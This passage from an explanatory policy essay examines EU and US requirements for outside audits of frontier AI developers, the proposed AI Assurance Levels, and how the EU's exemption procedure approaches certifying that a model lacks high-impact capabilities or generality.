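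The EU also expects developers to use outside evaluators, but the Commission warned in 2025 that this field was still developing and its methods might be inconsistent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what Amodei wanted was already law in Europe.

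American requirements are newer. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may have to start without an agreed standard.

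Audits vary in how thorough they are, so Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper also calls for auditors to have secure access to information that companies do not publish.

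A claim that a system lacks autonomy or generality would be more convincing if auditors had more access. An auditor who can only send prompts cannot try full fine-tuning, and one who can see the model but not the company's servers cannot confirm that every payment needs approval. But the assurance level describes the strength of the investigation, so a company could receive the highest level for an accurate claim that its model is extremely general and autonomous.

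### The nearest thing to certified absence

None of these schemes certifies that a system lacks autonomy or generality. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The American commitments also cover how companies manage risk. An auditor could find that a company followed all its procedures without showing that its model cannot act alone. Feng's autonomy certificate would support a more specific claim, but it is still a proposal.

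The closest existing procedure is an exception in EU law. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ training operations has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer has to supply evidence, such as test results, and the Commission strongly advises including details of the architecture, training data and expected tool use. Refusals, filters and other safeguards do not count as grounds for exemption, so the developer's case resembles an inability argument. The developer's extra duties continue while the Commission decides.

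If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when any important fact changes, and the Commission can reverse its decision. This gives the exemption some of the features a certificate needs. But the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A model too capable for an exemption in 2025 might qualify in 2027 because competing models had improved, even though it was just as useful to someone planning an attack.

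The exception for narrow models is closer to a finding that a model lacks generality. However, developers normally decide for themselves whether it applies, and the only test under the guidelines is what the model can do competently. A transcription model that could learn to write software with little further training would qualify on the same terms as one that would have to learn from scratch.
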